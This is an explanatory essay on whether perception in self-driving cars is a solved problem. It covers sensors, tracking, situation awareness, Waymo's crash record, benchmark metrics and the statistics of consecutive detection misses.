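# Is perception a solved problem for autonomous vehicles?

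## What perception means in a self-driving car

Perception in a self-driving car means turning sensor readings into a description of the car's surroundings, including where things are and how they are moving. Other software then uses that description to choose a path and a speed. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether perception is solved. Some think the best cars already detect and locate what matters on the road, and that the remaining difficulty is predicting what people will do next and deciding how to respond. Others think these cars still miss or misread things too often.

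The disagreement matters most when a company removes the human driver. A driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it. In a driverless car, nobody on board is responsible for noticing that the car has overlooked a cyclist. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with traffic signs. A neural network that reads speed limits and shows them on a head-up display only informs the driver, who can see when it is wrong. If a driverless car relies on such a network, the network must never err, or a monitor must catch its errors in time to prevent a catastrophe.

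Human supervision is an unreliable safeguard. Mica Endsley, a researcher on how people work with machines, describes an "automation conundrum" in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, in which more reliable automation makes its human overseers less likely to know what is happening and to be able to take over. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a sceptical review, cites a similar judgement that drivers cannot realistically stay alert and regain awareness of the road as soon as the system prompts them. A system that errs once a month may therefore be harder to supervise than one that errs every ten minutes.

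Both kinds of system are in everyday use. The Full Self-Driving feature that Tesla sold to car owners required a driver's constant attention, and the company added "Supervised" to the name in early 2024 (Miller, *Seeing Like a Sedan*). Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with no driver at all. It had opened its service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla now has robotaxis too, some without pedals or a steering wheel. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, compares Tesla's total with more than 200 million miles for Waymo, and points out that Tesla did not say whether its figure includes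 supervised driving. If it does, a human may have corrected some of the car's mistakes before anyone could count them.

All of these services work within an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours their makers designed them for. Perception that is good enough for a dry city street at 40 km/h may be useless on an icy motorway, so any verdict on it should specify the domain.

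### What each sensor measures

Sensing comes before interpretation. A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it, so it captures signs, lane paint and the colour of traffic lights, which were all made for human eyes. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it by comparing views from two cameras or successive frames as the car moves, as Miller explains. Cameras are also passive sensors, which means they need light from another source.

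Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Since the light travels out and back, the distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. A pulse reflected from a surface 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Repeating this in many directions produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions, each with the strength of its reflection. A point cloud shows shape very well but doesn't record colour. Some newer lidars also measure speed. The lidar on the truck that gathered the highway recordings in *TruckDrive* (2026) measures how fast the surface at each point is approaching or receding.

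Radar does something similar with radio waves. *TURBO* (2025), a paper on computing for self-driving cars, lists radar's outputs as distance, direction and velocity. Radar measures velocity using the Doppler effect, in which reflected waves return at a higher frequency if the object is approaching and a lower one if it is receding. It has a longer range than lidar and works better in rain and fog, but *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that radar's low resolution limits how finely it can classify what it detects. Many cars also carry microphones, mainly to detect sirens.

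Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one description, and it depends on timing as much as on geometry. *TruckDrive* kept its sensors within five milliseconds of one another, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers seven centimetres. If the gap were fifty milliseconds, the car would move 70 centimetres between the camera image and the lidar measurement, enough to attach a pedestrian's distance to the vehicle next to them.

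### One scene, step by step

A car is driving down a street at dusk at 50 km/h. Thirty metres ahead, a person in a dark coat stands beside a van at the kerb, facing the road, three metres from the car's line of travel. If the person steps out now at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, they will cross that line in just over two seconds, just as the car arrives. Hard braking on a dry road takes about 14 metres, so the car has 16 metres, or a little over a second, between its first sensor reading and the moment it must start braking.

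The software must first detect that something is there, distinct from its background. The dark coat gives the camera little contrast, and Miller observes that headlights help much less with people in dark clothes than with reflective things such as signs and tail lights. The lidar does not need daylight, but its points on the coat lie close to its points on the van, and the software may merge the two into one large object. Waymo (2026) describes its lidar as able to distinguish pedestrians from nearby vehicles by day and by night, but gives no error rate. A detector can also report a person where there is only a shadow, and a car that brakes hard for shadows is dangerous to whoever is following it. Engineers trade missed detections against false ones when they set how much evidence the detector needs.

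Classification labels each detected object by type. Later steps treat a pedestrian, unlike a post, as something that may walk into the road, so a wrong label causes errors there. In early systems, a programmer decided which facts to store about each object, perhaps a vehicle's type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the newer method, in which training determines what to record. The resulting list of numbers may capture the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs, and the angle of the head could be especially useful when the person is standing at the kerb.

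Next the software estimates position and speed. Position is fairly easy here, because fusion can match the lidar's distances to the camera's pixels. Speed is harder, because Doppler measurements capture only motion along the line between sensor and object. A person stepping off the kerb moves almost at right angles to that line, so only about 0.14 of their 1.4 metres per second is towards the car. The software has to estimate the rest from changes in their position.

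Tracking links successive detections into one object with a history, from which the car can estimate speed. Suppose each position carries an error of ten centimetres and the car takes ten readings a second. Two successive readings then give a speed that may be wrong by 1.4 metres per second, as much as the person's walking pace. Readings half a second apart cut the error to about 0.3 metres per second, but by then the car has travelled seven of its 16 metres. Tracking also fills in brief gaps in detection. Misses tend to come in runs, because whatever caused one, such as the dark coat, is likely to cause another in the next frame. If misses were independent, a detector that missed the person in one frame out of a hundred would miss five in a row only once in ten billion times. A tracker can also lose the person behind the van for a moment and then treat them as a new object with no history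 when they reappear.

Occupancy estimation determines which parts of the space around the car are filled, regardless of what fills them. This helps protect the car from objects that no label covers, such as a fallen branch or a mattress. Space that no sensor can reach, such as the pavement behind a van, has to be treated as unknown. A system that treats it as free won't anticipate a child running out from there.

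All these positions are relative to the car. To determine whether the person is on the pavement or in the road, the car must also find its own position on a map, which is called localisation. Automotive Dive explains that Waymo's cars do this by matching live sensor data against detailed custom maps. An error of half a metre could place the person in the lane instead of on the kerb. The map can also be out of date. If the city painted a crossing beside the van last week, the person is waiting to use a crossing that the car has no record of.

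Together these steps produce the scene model, which is the car's current internal description of the road, the objects on it and their states. *A Framework for a Capability-driven Evaluation of Scenario Understanding* (2025) repeats the research literature's standard definition of a scene as a snapshot that includes the scenery, the moving elements and the relationships among them. The relationships add information that a list of objects lacks, such as that a person has just climbed out of a van and is about to walk round it. A scenario is a sequence of such scenes over time.

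Engineers sometimes call an explicit description of this kind a "world model". *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* (2025), for example, uses the term for a structured store of facts. A second meaning, which has become more common, is a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict or generate how a scene will develop, often given the car's own actions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, calls the company's large driving network a world model and also describes a compact, structured representation of the world that its simulator uses. A car can have an accurate scene model without a learned world model, so progress on one does not necessarily mean progress on the other.

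Perception in the narrow sense ends with the scene model. Prediction then estimates what other road users will do in the next few seconds. Because people's intentions can't be observed directly, modern systems produce several possible futures with a probability for each. For a pedestrian, a forecast might assign a 90% chance to waiting and a 10% chance to stepping out. Prediction can fail even when every earlier step is right, for example if the system interprets a glance at a phone as a decision to wait.

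Planning chooses the path and speed. A sensible plan here is to move slightly away from the kerb and slow down early, since at 30 km/h the car needs only five metres to stop, instead of 14. A poor planner might consider only the most likely future and keep its speed. Planning also affects prediction, since the person may wait because the car is coming. Ullrich and colleagues report that cars drive more assertively when their predictions assume that others will react to the car's own plan, and more passively otherwise. Engineers therefore prefer to test planners in a closed loop, where the simulated world reacts to the car's actions.

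If the car hits the person, a bystander can't tell which step failed. The detector may have missed them, the software may have treated them and the van as one object, or it may have tracked them correctly but predicted that they would stay still. Investigators need the car's internal records to distinguish these failures, and some designs make that hard. An end-to-end system, a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a driving path or controls, may not contain a list of objects that an engineer can inspect.

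### Endsley's three levels

Long before robotaxis, people who studied pilots used the term "situation awareness" for what an operator must know. Endsley set out the usual definition in 1995, in a paper that IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes as a landmark. It has three levels: perceiving the elements in the surroundings, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their state into the near future. For example, a driver might perceive a van and a person at the kerb in failing light, comprehend that the person wants to cross and may not have seen the car, and project that the person could be in the lane in two seconds.

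Ullrich and colleagues map these levels onto the processing chain. Perceiving covers detection and tracking, along with noting the weather and the time of day. Projection corresponds to prediction and extends well into planning. Comprehension sits between them and has no established place in the software. Their example is a street with a school on one side and a school bus waiting on the other, just as lessons end. The sensors show a clear strip of road ahead. They would show much the same on a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where a car may reasonably use the clear strip. Outside the school, children may be about to come out between the parked vehicles, and even driving at the speed limit may be too fast. On a holiday, the danger mostly disappears. The researchers conclude that situational judgement, working out what a scene means for driving, is the most restricted part of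 current systems.

*AI Awareness* (2025), a review of awareness in AI systems, seems to contradict them because it uses Endsley's definition and rates the situational awareness of autonomous vehicles "High". That rating comes from a table that compares very different subjects on four kinds of awareness and lists the same vehicles as "No" on the other three. The rating is reasonable for such a broad comparison, but it has little bearing on how often a car misreads a situation such as a school run.

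When engineers talk about perception, they often mean only the first of Endsley's levels. Waymo, for example, uses the name "perceptual component" for the part of its system that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects and their attributes. A separate vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, deals with rare and complicated scenes, and a third part predicts what others will do and generates the car's path. Waymo's example of a complicated scene is a vehicle on fire, where the surrounding lanes may be physically clear but the right decision may be to turn round. If a car located the burning vehicle to the centimetre and drove past it, the perceptual component would still have worked as intended under Waymo's division of labour.

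Many critics would not accept that, because by perception they mean all three levels. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* lists situational awareness as an unsolved challenge and defines it as perception, comprehension and projection together. Much of its discussion, though, concerns human drivers who lose track of what the automation is doing. The wider usage has some justification. Ullrich and colleagues note that researchers sometimes treat situation awareness as a further development of perception, and that knowing what a scene means can help a car decide where to look. Still, an engineer who says that perception works and a critic who says that the car does not understand the road may both be right.

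### Three claims in the word "solved"

Even in the narrow sense, "perception is solved" can mean that the sensors gather enough information, that the software reliably finds and locates objects, or that the scene model is good enough to act on safely. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Whether the sensors gather enough information depends on physics and hardware. If the dark coat leaves no trace in the camera's pixels, no software can recover it. In Tesla's best-known argument on this question, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, told a 2019 audience that they had driven to the event using their eyes and their own neural networks, without shooting lasers. Human drivers show that light alone can carry enough information to drive about as well as humans do. Miller replies that eyes outperform cameras in the dark and that drivers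 also hear and feel the road. This debate concerns what a perfect interpreter could extract from the sensor readings, and it leaves open whether any existing software does so.

Researchers usually test how reliably perception software finds and locates objects by running it on recorded drives in which people have marked every object, then counting what it missed, invented or misplaced. High reliability is hard to measure this way. If each of Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California passes a hundred pedestrians, its cars have about five million encounters a day, and a system that failed once per million would fail about five times a day. Most of those failures would be harmless, since most pedestrians are not about to step into the road. But a test set with a few thousand pedestrians is too small to distinguish such a system from one that fails a hundred times as often. Failures also tend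 to occur in the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter, and recorded test drives contain few of them.

For a car with no driver, the claim that matters is that the scene model is good enough to act on safely. This does not require perfect detection, because a car can safely pass an object it cannot identify if it knows the space is occupied, and it can slow down for an area it cannot see. But a model can place every object correctly and still lack an important fact, such as that the space behind the van is unknown. People disagree about how much the model must contain. If it must include that a lane is closed, or that an officer's wave is a command, then the claim covers part of Endsley's second level, which many engineers who call perception solved never meant to include.

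Driverless mileage is more direct evidence about this last claim than any detection score, but it tests the whole driving system, not just perception. Planning software can compensate for mediocre perception by slowing the car past every parked van, or it can drive badly despite a flawless model of the scene if it takes too many risks.

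## The case that perception is largely solved

Amnon Shashua, a computer-vision researcher, made an early and careful case for this view. He co-founded Mobileye, an Israeli company whose driver-assistance technology was in about 10 million cars by 2017. In a talk at MIT that March, *The Convergence of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Towards Enabling Autonomous Driving* (Shashua, 2017), he divided the engineering of a driverless car into sensing, mapping and "driving policy", his name for planning how to drive among other road users. His "sensing" included interpreting the data, so it was roughly what others call perception. He described it as very difficult, but easier than mapping or driving policy.

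### Shashua's ranking

Shashua ranked object detection as the easiest problem in sensing. He meant detecting anything that software can draw a box around, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic signs, and he said that machines sometimes beat people at this narrow task. His evidence was automatic braking for pedestrians, which he said braked when no pedestrian was there about once in 30,000 hours of driving. His host at MIT, whose group had built a pedestrian detector for a Mercedes in 1995, recalled that the detector made ten errors every second.

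Free space, the area a car can drive into, was harder. Its edge can take any shape, and the software must also recognise whether that edge is a kerb, a barrier or a painted line. Some production cars already did this. The drivable path was the hardest. To find it, a system has to work out which lane leads to the exit, which lanes are about to merge and what the markings mean, so the input is an image and the output, in Shashua's words, is "a story". He said no system could yet do this.

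A post in *Estimated Tesla Autopilot miles reaches 1.3 billion*, a thread on a Tesla owners' forum, gives a stronger version of his claim, quoting him as saying of object detection that "this problem has been solved". The MIT transcript contains the same ranking but not that sentence. The closest he came was saying that locating objects was "not much of a challenge" any more. He made the same division in his slides for a trade show the next January, Mobileye's *Towards Autonomous Driving* (2018), where he labelled the detection of road users "mature technology" and called reading the roadway in enough detail for a driverless car "an open problem".

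The figure of 30,000 hours also covers only false alarms. Shashua explained that engineers tune driver assistance to avoid these, because owners would return a car that braked for shadows, and that they accept a few missed detections because a human is watching. A driverless car must avoid both kinds of error. When an audience member objected that any missed object might be fatal, Shashua answered that combining several types of sensor could bring both error rates to zero, and that this was still the easy problem.

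Two years later, in MIT Technology Review's *The three challenges keeping cars from being fully autonomous* (2019), he quantified how much perception still had to improve. He started from a rate of one road death per million hours of driving in the United States. Without drunk driving and texting, he estimated, the rate would be about one per ten million hours, so a driverless car's perception should fail no more often than that. The best driver-assistance systems misperceived something once every tens of thousands of hours, which he called a "three-orders-of-magnitude gap".

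He proposed to close it with redundant sensors and detailed maps. If the cameras fail once in 10,000 hours, lidar and radar together fail equally rarely, and the failures are independent, then both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But the failures may not be independent, because the person in a dark coat beside a van is hard for both cameras and lidar to pick out.

### Who has said it since

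Shashua still holds that planning is harder than perception, mainly because it needs more data. A detector's output doesn't change the scene in front of it, so engineers can record drives once and train on them repeatedly. A planner's choices change what other drivers do, so in principle every new version needs new data. He repeated the argument on Mobileye's *MBLY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* in January 2026 and said the company now trains its planner in simulators that can run a billion hours of driving overnight.

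*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect that a network trained to imitate drivers will have trouble learning rare situations. Suppose a rare situation makes up a fraction p of the training examples. After T examples the network has seen it about pT times, and each time it pushes the network in the same direction. Most of the other examples are ordinary scenes in which a driver could reasonably have done several things but the recording shows only one. Those examples push the network in random directions, and the accumulated noise grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the data. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore p√(Td). The network needs at least about 1/(dp²) examples to learn the rare situation, so one that is ten times as rare needs a hundred times as much data.

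The argument is about end-to-end imitation, but it also suggests why detection has advanced faster. There is usually one right answer to where a pedestrian is, so ordinary examples add much less noise. A type of object that is ten times as rare then needs roughly ten times as much data, which is still a lot.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, describes a similar order of progress in *Building the World’s Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024). He says that a new kind of image-recognition network gave perception a large boost around 2012, but that attempts to extend it to other parts of driving had limited success. Prediction and planning improved from about 2017, with the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Gill Pratt, head of Toyota's research institute, said in an interview around 2020 that prediction was "by far" the most problematic of perception,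 prediction and planning (Ross, *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars*). Neither man called perception solved, and Pratt's colleague Wolfram Burgard pointed out in the same interview that a car may struggle to tell a real person from one painted on the side of a truck.

Others have made broader or different claims. Elon Musk has said that self-driving is solved, which would cover planning as well as perception. Electrek (2025) contrasts his statement with a warning from Andrej Karpathy, his former head of AI, that success has not arrived yet. A manager at WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company, told a conference that the technology was "clearly mature enough to scale" and that regulation was the remaining obstacle (Fortune (2025)). This implies that the scene model is good enough to act on, at least where WeRide operates. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said in February 2026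 that cameras already gather enough information and that extracting it is "an AI problem" (Finviz). His claim is about the sensors, and it implies that the software still needs work.

Shashua now emphasizes comprehension. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) quotes him as saying that driving involves making decisions among other people and is "not just a geometric perception problem". His example is a police officer blocking a road. Mobileye's safety software will keep the car from hitting the officer, but the car also has to understand that it should wait or take another route instead of overtaking. A slower vision-language model provides that understanding, and Shashua does not consider the model critical to safety.

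### The record of driverless fleets

The strongest evidence that perception is largely solved is the safety record of driverless cars. In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to the end of June in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

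Waymo's safety site reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars, against a human benchmark of 3.77. For serious-injury crashes, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. Over 270 million miles, those figures and the 95% reduction imply about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 57. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

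The counts come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault and publishes the report identifiers so that outsiders can check its work. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), Waymo has focused its site on injuries and airbag deployments since June 2025 because they measure safety directly.

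The human benchmark is harder to get right because crash rates vary by location. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a fleet could appear to improve by shifting more of its driving to Phoenix. Waymo (2025) therefore adjusts the benchmark to match where its cars drive. The company also began reading the case files for injuries of unknown severity and counting them, which can only raise its total.

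Peer-reviewed studies have found that Waymo's driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An early study by Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer over 7.14 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. Crashes between vehicles at intersections that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent than with human drivers (confidence interval 76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or only one vehicle were also less frequent by statistically significant amounts, and no crash type was significantly more frequent. The breakdown matters for perception because a car that often overlooked cyclists or crossing traffic should do badly in those categories even if its total looked good.

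Insurance claims are another check, since they depend on who was liable. Dolgov cites a joint study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 3.8 million miles, in which property-damage claims fell by 76% and there were no bodily-injury claims. The distance was short, but the method leaves out crashes in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo, which are weak evidence of what the Waymo could detect. Dolgov says most of Waymo's collisions are of that kind.

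### What few crashes imply about perception

This record supports the conclusion that the scene model is good enough for Waymo's planner to drive with far fewer injuries than people do, but only inside the company's operating domain. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, 270 million miles is 18 million hours, so three serious crashes would be one every six million hours. Even if faulty perception had caused all three, that rate is close to Shashua's limit of one failure every ten million hours. His limit applies to perception errors, though, and crash reports reveal only the errors that ended in a crash.

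A car also doesn't need better than human perception to crash less often than human drivers. Many people crash because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Shashua estimates that eliminating drunk driving and texting would cut the death rate by a factor of ten. A machine that saw no better than a sober, attentive person could therefore achieve much of the reduction Waymo reports because it is never drunk, tired or distracted. People who call perception solved can accept this, since sober human eyesight is a reasonable standard for a car. But it makes the crash record weak evidence that the cars see better than people do.

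Cautious driving could also account for some of the improvement. A collision at 30 km/h has about a third of the energy of one at 50, so a slower car injures fewer people even if it hits as many things. This would show up in Waymo's headline figures, which count injuries. But a car has to detect a hazard before it can slow down for it. A car that drove slowly everywhere would be safe but, as Shashua says of such cars, not useful, and Waymo's ridership suggests that passengers find its cars useful.

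Reliance on maps is a more serious reservation. Shashua told his MIT audience that maps exist to "lower the bar", because machine perception was very far from human perception and cars needed information that people manage without. A prepared map supplies lane connections and road edges, so a fleet can be safe without having solved the drivable-path problem, which he ranked hardest. Defenders can point out that no map shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The low rate of pedestrian injuries must therefore depend a good deal on live detection. That rate is good evidence for the part of perception that Shashua called mature, but much weaker evidence that the car could interpret an unfamiliar junction without a map. Mobileye's answer is to build its maps automatically from the cameras of ordinary cars, which keeps the maps current and provides a check on what the car sees.

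Shashua also warned in the same talk that a company could produce misleading statistics by driving a million miles in simple areas and avoiding complicated ones. Waymo's adjustment for location removes much of this problem within its five metropolitan areas, but it cannot show how the cars would perform in places they have never driven. Dolgov replies that the service runs in dense cities, day and night, through fog, rain and dust storms. Mobileye concedes more, describing the long tail as the difference between tightly limited robotaxis and self-driving that works widely.

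Waymo thinks the question should be judged by results. Srikanth Thirumalai, a senior engineer there, told Fortune (2025) that systems can be compared objectively only by their safety records at scale, and that he would welcome a different system that matched Waymo's. But he does not treat that record as proof that the work is finished. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports his view that the newest end-to-end networks, which Waymo has also tried, do not offer enough assurance of safety on their own.

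### Remote assistance

A driverless car may also get help from people its passengers never see. When it is unclear how a Waymo should proceed, for example because cones have closed its usual lane, the car can contact a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and picks a lane or draws a path. Waymo calls this "fleet response". The worker advises but does not steer, and the car's software still handles collision avoidance.

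How often the cars request remote help is much less well documented than how often they crash. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise has since closed its service, and its figure is weak evidence about Waymo in 2026. Waymo's safety site counts crashes but not requests for help, so cars with the same record could differ widely in how often they ask for it. In his 2025 talk, Karpathy pointed out that people are still "in the loop" behind Waymo's cars, and Electrek adds that Tesla's robotaxi launch relied on such people even more.

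Remote workers cannot explain most of the fall in pedestrian and cyclist injuries. If a pedestrian steps out and the car has one second to brake, a remote worker has no time to look at the video and respond. A car that has failed to detect a cyclist will not request help either. Remote workers can still prevent some crashes indirectly, when a car that can't tell whether an object is a paper bag or a rock stops and requests help instead of driving on.

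The help matters more for situational judgement. Shashua's blocked road is a typical case. He told investors that vision-language models could replace the remote operator in many such scenes. Looking towards 2030, Mobileye describes the next major shift as driving with interventions rare enough for large-scale deployment.

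## The case that perception is not reliable enough

Safety engineers who think perception is still too unreliable mostly accept that it works well on average. They object that the average mainly reflects easy cases, while driverless cars injure people in the few hard ones. Two of the best-known critics are Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, and Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University.

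Cummings described a recent experiment in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Her group took cars in automatic driving mode to a test track and sent them towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph a couple of hundred times. She concluded that one driver-assistance system now on sale cannot reliably detect a pedestrian, though she did not name it or give its miss rate. Makers of driver assistance accept some missed detections, so the result is weak evidence about a robotaxi with lidar. But it shows that a product sold in 2026 can fail at the kind of task Shashua ranked as the easiest in 2017.

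Cummings wants regulators to test a car's perception before the car goes on sale. In *Missy Cummings*, an early 2025 interview from the Center for Auto Safety, she proposed showing the car's software a series of images to classify. If it did well enough, it would go on to a test with moving objects. These tests would need a pass mark, and the score that researchers normally use would be a poor basis for one.

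### Average precision

A detector gives each object it reports a confidence between 0 and 1, and engineers choose a threshold below which the car ignores the report. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

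AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

A detector that finds every object with no false detections scores 1. Researchers calculate a score for each type of object, then average the scores.

The two best-known public tests are nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and the Waymo Open Dataset. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of the real object, and the score averages the results for distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The strongest version of BEVFusion, a research system that combines cameras with lidar, scored 0.75 on nuScenes in 2022, and MV2DFusion reached about 0.78 in 2024. Waymo's test requires the predicted box to overlap the real one. BEVFusion scored about 0.81 on the harder setting of this test, which includes objects that reflected only a few lidar pulses. The companies that run robotaxis do not publish comparable scores for the software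 in their cars.

False alarms and slightly misplaced boxes also lower the score, so a score of 0.78 does not mean that the system misses 22% of road users. It is also impossible to tell from the score which objects the system misses. Suppose a recording shows ten pedestrians, and three detectors each produce no false alarms. One never finds the two furthest pedestrians, another never finds the two nearest, and the third finds everyone but misses each of them in one frame out of five. All three have perfect precision up to a recall of 0.8, so all three score 0.8, even though the detector that misses the nearest pedestrians is the most dangerous.

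The tests are also limited in range, object types and length. The nuScenes score counts cars only out to 50 metres and pedestrians out to 40, and a car on a motorway at 110 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.6 seconds. Its ten object types do not include animals, wheelchairs, pushchairs or debris. Each dataset's test set contains 150 clips of 20 seconds, or 50 minutes of driving. Shashua was worried about errors that occur once in tens of thousands of hours, and a 50-minute test is unlikely to contain one.

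### How far away detection becomes reliable

*Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the score with a distance. It starts with a recording of one car following another on a motorway. The detector's confidence is at least 0.9 when the leading car is near, but beyond about 70 metres it fluctuates and briefly falls as low as 0.24, although the car stays in the frame. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would repeatedly lose and regain the leading car.

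Their measure rates each detection by multiplying its confidence by its overlap with the real object. Overlap here means the area that the predicted and real boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 therefore rates 0.72. The perception characteristics distance is the greatest distance x at which the rating y is likely enough to exceed a chosen quality:

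PCD = max{x : P(y > y*) > p*}

If both thresholds, y* and p*, are 0.5, this is the furthest point at which the detector is more likely than not to give a rating above 0.5. To estimate the probability, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the ratings at different distances, find where the scatter of the ratings changes abruptly, and assume a normal distribution within each stretch. They also average the distance over many pairs of thresholds. An engineer designing emergency braking might choose low thresholds to get an earlier but less certain warning, while one designing lane keeping might choose high thresholds.

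The researchers tested ten off-the-shelf camera networks on 1,231 images of a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian, taken on a closed road in Virginia at distances from 4 to 250 metres. In 11 of 16 experiments the new measure broadly agreed with the old scores, but in the others the differences could be large. On a rainy night, the network DyHead had the highest average precision for detecting the car, but its average reliable distance was 22 metres, compared with 37 metres for GLIP. Even in clear daylight, where the rankings mostly agreed, two networks with average precision of 0.58 and 0.59 had reliable distances of 90 and 43 metres.

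In clear daylight, the best network's average detection distance for the dummy pedestrian was only 24 metres. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, calculates that a car at 30 mph needs about 26 metres to stop comfortably on dry asphalt, including a second to react, and 51 metres on wet. The best network would therefore detect the pedestrian too late for a comfortable stop. Robotaxis are probably much better than this, since Jiang and colleagues did not train the networks on their images and used no lidar or radar. Their averages also include results at very strict thresholds.

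A distance is easier to use than an average precision because an engineer can compare it with the stopping distance and lower the car's speed to match. But the definition uses the furthest distance at which the detector passes, so a detector that worked at 60 metres and failed at 30 would still score 60. The definition also relies on the chance of a good detection at each distance, which doesn't show whether bad detections occur singly or in long runs.

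### Misses in a row

A car travelling at 30 mph covers a mile in two minutes, so cameras taking ten frames a second record 1,200 frames a mile. Suppose there is always one object in view that matters, and the detector misses it in one frame out of 1,000. It will then miss the object 1.2 times a mile on average. Most of these misses are harmless, because a tracker can fill in a missing tenth of a second.

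Five misses in a row are more serious, because the car travels almost seven metres in that half-second. If misses were independent, the chance of missing any given five frames in a row would be (1/1,000)⁵, or one in a million billion. At 1,200 frames a mile, the car would lose an object for half a second about once in 830 billion miles. Drivers in the United States together cover that distance in about three months.

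Real misses tend to come in runs, as with the dark coat at dusk. Let q be the chance that a miss continues into the next frame. A gap, meaning a run of consecutive missed frames, then lasts 1/(1 − q) frames on average. New gaps therefore begin 1.2(1 − q) times a mile, and gaps of at least n frames occur 1.2(1 − q)qⁿ⁻¹ times a mile. In every row below, the detector still misses one frame in 1,000.

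| Chance that a miss continues into the next frame | Miles between gaps of five frames or more | Miles between gaps of more than ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 830 billion | practically never |
| 10% | 9,300 | 9 billion |
| 50% | 27 | 1,700 |
| 90% | 13 | 24 |

The per-frame miss rate alone doesn't show whether a detector will lose an object every 13 miles or almost never. The table also shows how much tracking helps. If a tracker can follow an object for a second without a new detection, only gaps of more than ten frames matter. When a miss has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, these gaps are less than one-sixtieth as common as the half-second ones. At 90%, they are still about half as common, so the tracker doesn't help much. It doesn't help at all with a person the detector has never found, because there is no track to continue.

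A second type of sensor helps if it fails at different times. Suppose lidar also misses the object during one in ten of the long gaps in the camera's detections. The car in the bottom row would then lose the object completely every 240 miles instead of every 24. If the lidar's failures were unrelated to the camera's, the improvement would be far greater.

These distances are illustrative, and a real car is often not close to anything it might hit. Waymo's crash record suggests that dangerous gaps in its perception are extremely rare. But the calculation supports the critics' claim that a low miss rate per frame, which is roughly what benchmarks measure, cannot show that a detector is safe.

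### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy makes a related argument about how long it takes to get from a good demonstration to a reliable product. He often recalls riding around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars, in 2013 or 2014 by his account. The drive lasted about half an hour and was perfect, with no interventions, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. Electrek reported that in June 2025 he told an audience the problem was still unsolved.

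He explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first "nine". The next steps are 99%, 99.9% and so on, and in his experience each takes about the same amount of work. He called this a "march of nines" and estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines during his five years there. A perfect half-hour drive is therefore weak evidence of reliability. A car that made a serious mistake once every ten hours would complete 95% of such drives without one.

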